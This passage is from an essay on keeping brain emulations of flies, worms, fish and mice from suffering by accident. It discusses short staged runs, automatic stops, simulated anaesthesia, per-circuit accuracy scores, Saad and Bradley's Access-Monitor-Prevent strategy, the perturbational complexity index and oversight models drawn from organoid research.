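| Days | Slow changes like the injured flies' hypersensitivity, in models that can change |

A laboratory could start with a run of a tenth of a second, inspect the results and double the length each time. If a fault takes t seconds to show, and t is longer than the first run, the run that reveals it lasts less than 2t seconds, and all the runs together last less than 4t. The model would therefore run for less than four minutes in total before revealing a fault that takes a minute to show, compared with perhaps 60 hours if it ran unattended over a weekend. While the model is stopped between runs, the modeller can examine every neuron in it, which nobody can do with an animal.

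The limit has to apply to simulated time. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran much slower than real time, but a small model on fast hardware could run much faster. A technician who checked after a minute might find that the model had already simulated an hour.

An automatic stop would protect the model while nobody was watching. Suppose each of the 30 abdominal nociceptors fires once every ten seconds in a resting fly. Together they would produce about three spikes a second and would practically never reach 30 in one second by chance. A program that stopped at 30 spikes in one second would therefore hardly ever stop needlessly, but a single nociceptor stuck at 51 spikes a second would trigger it in little more than half a second. A limit for the PPL1 neurons would be harder to choose because their normal activity changes with hunger.

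A program could also give the model the same weak pulse repeatedly and stop the run if the responses keep growing. Doctors sometimes stimulate parts of a patient's brain with a small pulse once a second to find where seizures begin. In the inner part of the temporal lobe, the responses can grow from pulse to pulse until a seizure starts, and then the area stops responding. Destexhe and colleagues caution that seizures elsewhere in the cortex may not follow this pattern.

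A simulated anaesthetic would add some protection during these runs. Researchers have already imitated anaesthesia in whole-brain models by blocking the simulated receptors that excite neurons or strengthening those that inhibit them. The models switched to slow waves, and their responses to a pulse became less complex. In real brains, sleep and anaesthesia also mainly affect how far activity spreads. An injected current makes a neuron in a cat's cortex fire about as many spikes during deep sleep as when the cat is awake. So a modeller might be able to check local connections under simulated anaesthesia, without the widespread activity that is necessary for consciousness according to many theories.

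Simulated anaesthesia isn't a complete solution. Anaesthetised neurons respond less precisely, so a circuit could pass the test under anaesthesia but still fail it when awake. Slow waves in the cortex won't reassure someone who thinks feeling arises in the brainstem. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has no separate receptor types for an anaesthetic to act on, so a modeller could only increase all inhibition, which might do little more than silence the model. The model also has to be run awake eventually to be of much use.

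### Comparing the model with the animal

Once a model runs normally for a few minutes, modellers can compare it with recordings from living animals. Matching resting activity isn't enough. The 2026 paper *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* argues that similar activity can occur in conscious and unconscious brains. A network can also match resting activity for the wrong reasons. Destexhe and colleagues describe a simulation with two settings for how quickly neurons tire. The network looked much the same at rest with either setting, but when the researchers stimulated it, only the network whose neurons tired more quickly fell silent all at once.

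For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want modellers to compare responses to controlled stimulation, not just ordinary activity. They propose building an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences every other. Randi and colleagues' atlas of the worm's head is a large part of an effectome for the worm. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests further tests for an emulated fly, such as whether its internal compass works as it does in a living fly, but notes that the field hasn't agreed on a full list.

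The most useful comparison for detecting suffering is probably whether the model recovers from a harmful stimulus as quickly as the real animal. A real worm flees for about a minute and a half after a five-second shock, and a faithful model should do the same. Such comparisons need recordings from frightened or injured animals. It makes sense to use existing recordings first, since making new ones would hurt more animals to protect software that may not feel anything.

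### Why 99.9% is not enough

If a model of the male fly has 166,700 neurons and 99.9% of them behave correctly, about 167 don't. Those 167 could include every cell in several groups that matter for suffering. The table shows the score if one group is entirely wrong and every other neuron is right.

| Faulty group | Number of cells | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal nociceptors | about 30 | 99.98% |
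| PPL1 dopamine neurons, both sides | about 24 | 99.99% |
| APL neurons | 2 | 99.999% |

Errors in these models tend to cluster. A program that misidentifies one neuron's transmitter is likely to misidentify those of similar neurons too, and a missing neuromodulator affects every cell that responds to it. If the 167 errors were instead scattered at random, the chance that any of the 30 nociceptors was wrong would be only 3%, and one wrong nociceptor might not do much harm. Shiu and colleagues' model also passed most of its tests with half of its inhibition gone.

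A score also covers only recorded neurons. The best recordings of larval zebrafish reach about 80% of the brain, which leaves some 20,000 neurons unchecked. It would be better to report accuracy separately for each known group of aversive neurons and for the cells that inhibit it, and to judge the emulation by the lowest figure. The accuracy of an unmeasured group should count as unknown, whatever the overall score.

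### Access, monitor, prevent

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a more ambitious strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Developers would create an advanced digital system only if they could tell what it would experience. They would then monitor it and keep it out of any state associated with suffering.

Access depends on a variant of Chalmers's gradual replacement argument, in which experience changes instead of fading. (In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts also gave gradual replacement as a reason to think digital minds are possible.) Suppose scientists replace someone's neurons with chips that do the same job while the person looks at a red apple, and the finished digital brain would see the apple as green. If each step replaces a tenth of the brain, ten steps are enough, so at least one must change the experience noticeably.

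The scientists could then switch that part back and forth between neurons and chips, and the colour the person sees when looking at the apple would change each time. The person's brain would work in the same way throughout, so they would insist that nothing was happening. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice such a change. They conclude that if the digital brain has experiences at all, these must be similar to the original's.

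Developers can use the argument to prevent suffering even though it doesn't establish that the digital brain is conscious. If the brain isn't conscious, it can't suffer, and if it is, developers can use what they know about human brains to recognise the states to avoid. The argument only requires that the replacement be physically possible, not that anyone carry it out.

Brain emulation fits this strategy well, because an accurate emulation of a person works like a human brain by design. Most other kinds of advanced AI would fail the test, so Saad and Bradley think there is a moral reason to prefer emulation. They would let developers shield an emulation from stimuli that cause suffering, but not delete its "pain center", because the edited system would no longer match a normal human. Silencing an emulation's nociceptors might count as shielding, since it stops harmful signals where they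 enter the nervous system.

The strategy is much harder to apply to animals, and Saad and Bradley leave that extension for future work. Researchers studying human brains can use people's reports of their experience, but nobody knows what a fly's normal experience is like, or whether it has any. Like Chalmers's version, the argument also requires a subject with beliefs about its own experience, and a fly may not have such beliefs.

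The test covers only digital systems that work like a normally functioning human, so the rule would forbid creating seriously faulty emulations, which are the most likely to suffer by accident. But developers might not know that an emulation was faulty until they had created it. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that developers would need to verify in theory, without building the system, that it would work like a normally functioning human, and that this gets harder as systems become more complicated.

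Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary company that builds Emma, an emulation based on thousands of people. The company could monitor her for states known to involve suffering in humans, but these signs might not apply for much of her development, when she is in states that no human brain is ever in. Engineers adjust her for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking even resembles a dream or psychosis. An animal emulation could go through a similar period of adjustment, though presumably a much shorter one.

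The company also has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. Animal modellers could unintentionally prevent only the appearance too. If they adjusted a model until the automatic stops no longer triggered, they might only have moved the abnormal activity to cells that weren't on the list. To guard against this, they could leave some aversive cells out of tuning and check them only at the end. Modellers already hold back some recordings in the same way to test whether a model predicts new data.

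### A consciousness test from the clinic

The perturbational complexity index, a medical test that Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, might seem to avoid these problems. It estimates whether a person is conscious from how the cortex responds to a magnetic pulse, so the person doesn't have to perceive, understand or do anything. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review of the technique, recommends this kind of approach for patients whose brain injuries may have cut them off from their senses and muscles, a position similar to that of a model without a body.

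A magnetic coil delivers more than 150 pulses to one spot on the head, and electrodes record the average response over the following 300 milliseconds. A program turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros, in which a one means that a particular place in the cortex was significantly active at a particular moment. It then measures how far the grid can be compressed, using a method that counts new patterns as it reads along. In the sequence 0101010101010101 it finds three, because everything after the first two digits repeats them. In 0001101001000101, which is just as long, it finds six. The index is

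PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy, which corrects for the share of ones. Long, repetitive grids score close to 0 and random ones close to 1. In deep sleep the pulse produces a simple, mostly local response. In wakefulness the response spreads and varies from place to place, so it compresses less.

Researchers later tested the index on 150 people who could communicate, some of whom had brain injuries. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports that a cutoff of 0.31 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states. Scores were below the cutoff during deep sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. They were above it during wakefulness, dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, under which people can have vivid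 experiences while cut off from their surroundings.

The same study then applied the cutoff to patients with disorders of consciousness. The index was above it in 94.7% of minimally conscious patients, who showed occasional signs of awareness. Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow and found that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff. So did four of their 11 patients who showed only reflexes. Six months later, one of these four had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Those two may have been conscious but unable to show it, or their scores may have been false positives. Even in humans, it's hard to check the index when the person can't report anything.

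There are several reasons not to apply the cutoff to a brain model. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) calculates the index for simulated human brains in which a few equations represent each region, using the region's voltage. Destexhe and colleagues describe similar models that score high when simulating wakefulness and low when simulating sleep. Hardly anyone would say that these models are conscious. They reproduce the pattern of activity that accompanies consciousness in people, and the index measures only that pattern.

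The method also varies between systems. Some modellers use a 50-millisecond pulse and others a repeating force, and a simulation may lack the noise that determines what counts as significant in a real recording. Destexhe and colleagues write that the adapted versions of the index "cannot infer consciousness directly". Integrated information theory inspired the index, yet its supporters would expect a simulated brain on an ordinary computer to score highly and feel almost nothing.

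Even a valid score would not measure suffering. A person should score above 0.31 whether they have toothache or are enjoying lunch. A fault could also lower the score, since blocking fast inhibition reduces the complexity of the response in cortical slices. A model with dangerously weak inhibition might therefore appear less conscious than a healthy one. The index is more useful for checking the simulated anaesthetic. Versions of it distinguish waking from anaesthetised rats and mice, so a mouse model that is supposed to be anaesthetised should respond to a pulse as an anaesthetised mouse does.

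### Checks that need to know what suffering looks like

The automatic stops and monitoring that Saad and Bradley propose depend on knowing which activity goes with suffering. If the list of aversive cells is wrong, a model could pass every check that uses it and still be in distress.

Modellers can reduce this dependence by using a healthy, unstressed animal as the standard. If every neuron in the model behaves as it does in that animal, the model should be no worse off than the animal, and nobody needs to know which neurons are involved in suffering. This is perhaps the best argument that high fidelity protects against suffering. At present the approach works only in part, because many neurons have never been recorded, and a model that perfectly matched an animal held still under a microscope could reproduce that animal's stress.

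The other difficulty is that some faults appear only when the whole model runs. A zebrafish model struggles when its swimming has no effect, and this response depends on its brain, body and surroundings together. If such a model can feel, it may first suffer during the initial test of whether it gives up as a real fish would.

Testing parts of the emulation separately makes accidental suffering less likely. It should reveal connections with the wrong sign and missing inhibition within a circuit, so the modeller can correct them before running anything that might feel. It won't reveal faults that arise between circuits, and cutting a circuit off from its normal inputs can create abnormal activity that the complete model wouldn't have.

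Short runs limit the harm that any remaining faults can do. Ten seconds of distress in one copy of a fly model would be regrettable if flies can feel, but a thousand copies left in distress over a 60-hour weekend would go through more than 20 million times as much. Researchers already accept brief, mild distress in live animals when the purpose is good enough, so it would be odd to demand more certainty before a ten-second run of an emulation, which is less likely to feel. The case for caution is stronger for a model that runs for hours, has working neuromodulators and lives in a body, but by then earlier runs should have taught researchers a good deal about it.

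### Who requires any of this

None of the main institutions in the field checks emulations for suffering before or during a first run. Zanichelli and colleagues call for stricter tests of emulations but explicitly leave aside ethics and questions about consciousness. That is a reasonable limit for a technical survey, but it means that the field's most thorough guide to building emulations contains no advice on protecting them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A field that small could probably agree on a few precautions quickly.

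Eon announced in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations, which it expected to share in the "medium-term future" after asking for comments. The announcement doesn't mention welfare. The framework could still help if it required separate scores for aversive circuits, or tests of how the model recovers from a disturbance. A single overall percentage would help much less. The Carboncopies Foundation is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge to test validation methods, and it counts emotional valence among the things a mind emulation should get right.

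Animal research law covers living animals. The European Union's directive, for example, protects live vertebrates, including larvae that can feed themselves, and live cephalopods such as octopuses. It therefore protects a week-old zebrafish that has started to feed but not an emulation of it, and it doesn't protect fruit flies, living or emulated. The directive also requires laboratories to use a method without live animals when a satisfactory one is available. A good emulation would count as such a method, so the law could encourage laboratories to use emulations without checking whether they can feel.

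*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint prompted by Eon's fly, asserts that no legal or ethical framework covers creating, purely for use, something that can suffer. That claim seems right about animal research law but too strong about ethics, since Sandberg's principle and Saad and Bradley's strategy both address the problem, although following them is voluntary. The preprint also argues that emulation makes digital suffering measurable. Emulation lets scientists measure every spike, but they still have to decide which spikes, if any, amount to suffering.

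### What the organoid researchers did

Researchers who grow human brain organoids face a similar problem and have gone further in discussing it. Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California in November 2025, and the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* summarises the meeting. Some organoids now contain one to two million neurons, at least as many as a bee's brain. The participants thought current organoids unlikely to be sentient, partly because they lack connections between thalamus and cortex and, unless transplanted, have no senses or body. They also agreed that there is no definitive scientific marker of consciousness.

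Several participants wanted monitoring to begin before there is clear evidence of sentience. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that seem sentient, and watching for sustained rhythms or signs that the tissue represents its own state. They also proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a mandatory ethics review, but participants at the meeting didn't decide which combinations.

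Organoid research has more oversight than emulation. Some universities have committees for stem cell research, and animal committees review transplants into living animals. But these committees assess one project at a time, and no central register records how much organoid work is under way. The main professional guidelines have had three substantial revisions in 18 years, and for organoids in a dish, however complex, they require only that researchers report the work. The animal committees also assume that a species' capacities stay the same, which may not hold for a mouse with human brain tissue.

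The working groups at the 2025 Asilomar Conference generally preferred guidance to binding rules, and warned that a bureaucratic system would fail. Much of this would suit emulation too. It would make sense to require a review when a model can enter a lasting aversive state, or when a laboratory plans to run it for hours or in many copies. These would be better triggers than size, because a simulated cortex with millions of neurons might be less likely to feel than a much smaller model with a brainstem, a body and working neuromodulators. Unlike organoids, most emulations have a living original to compare them with.

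Enforcement would be harder. The Asilomar groups suggested that journals could ask for proof of ethical review and funders could make review a condition of their grants. This would be much less restrictive than Metzinger's moratorium and would reach most laboratories that build emulations, but not someone who downloads a connectome and connects it to Doom. The institutes that publish connectomes could reach that person by including a list of the known aversive cells with the data. An AI model writing the code could also read the list.
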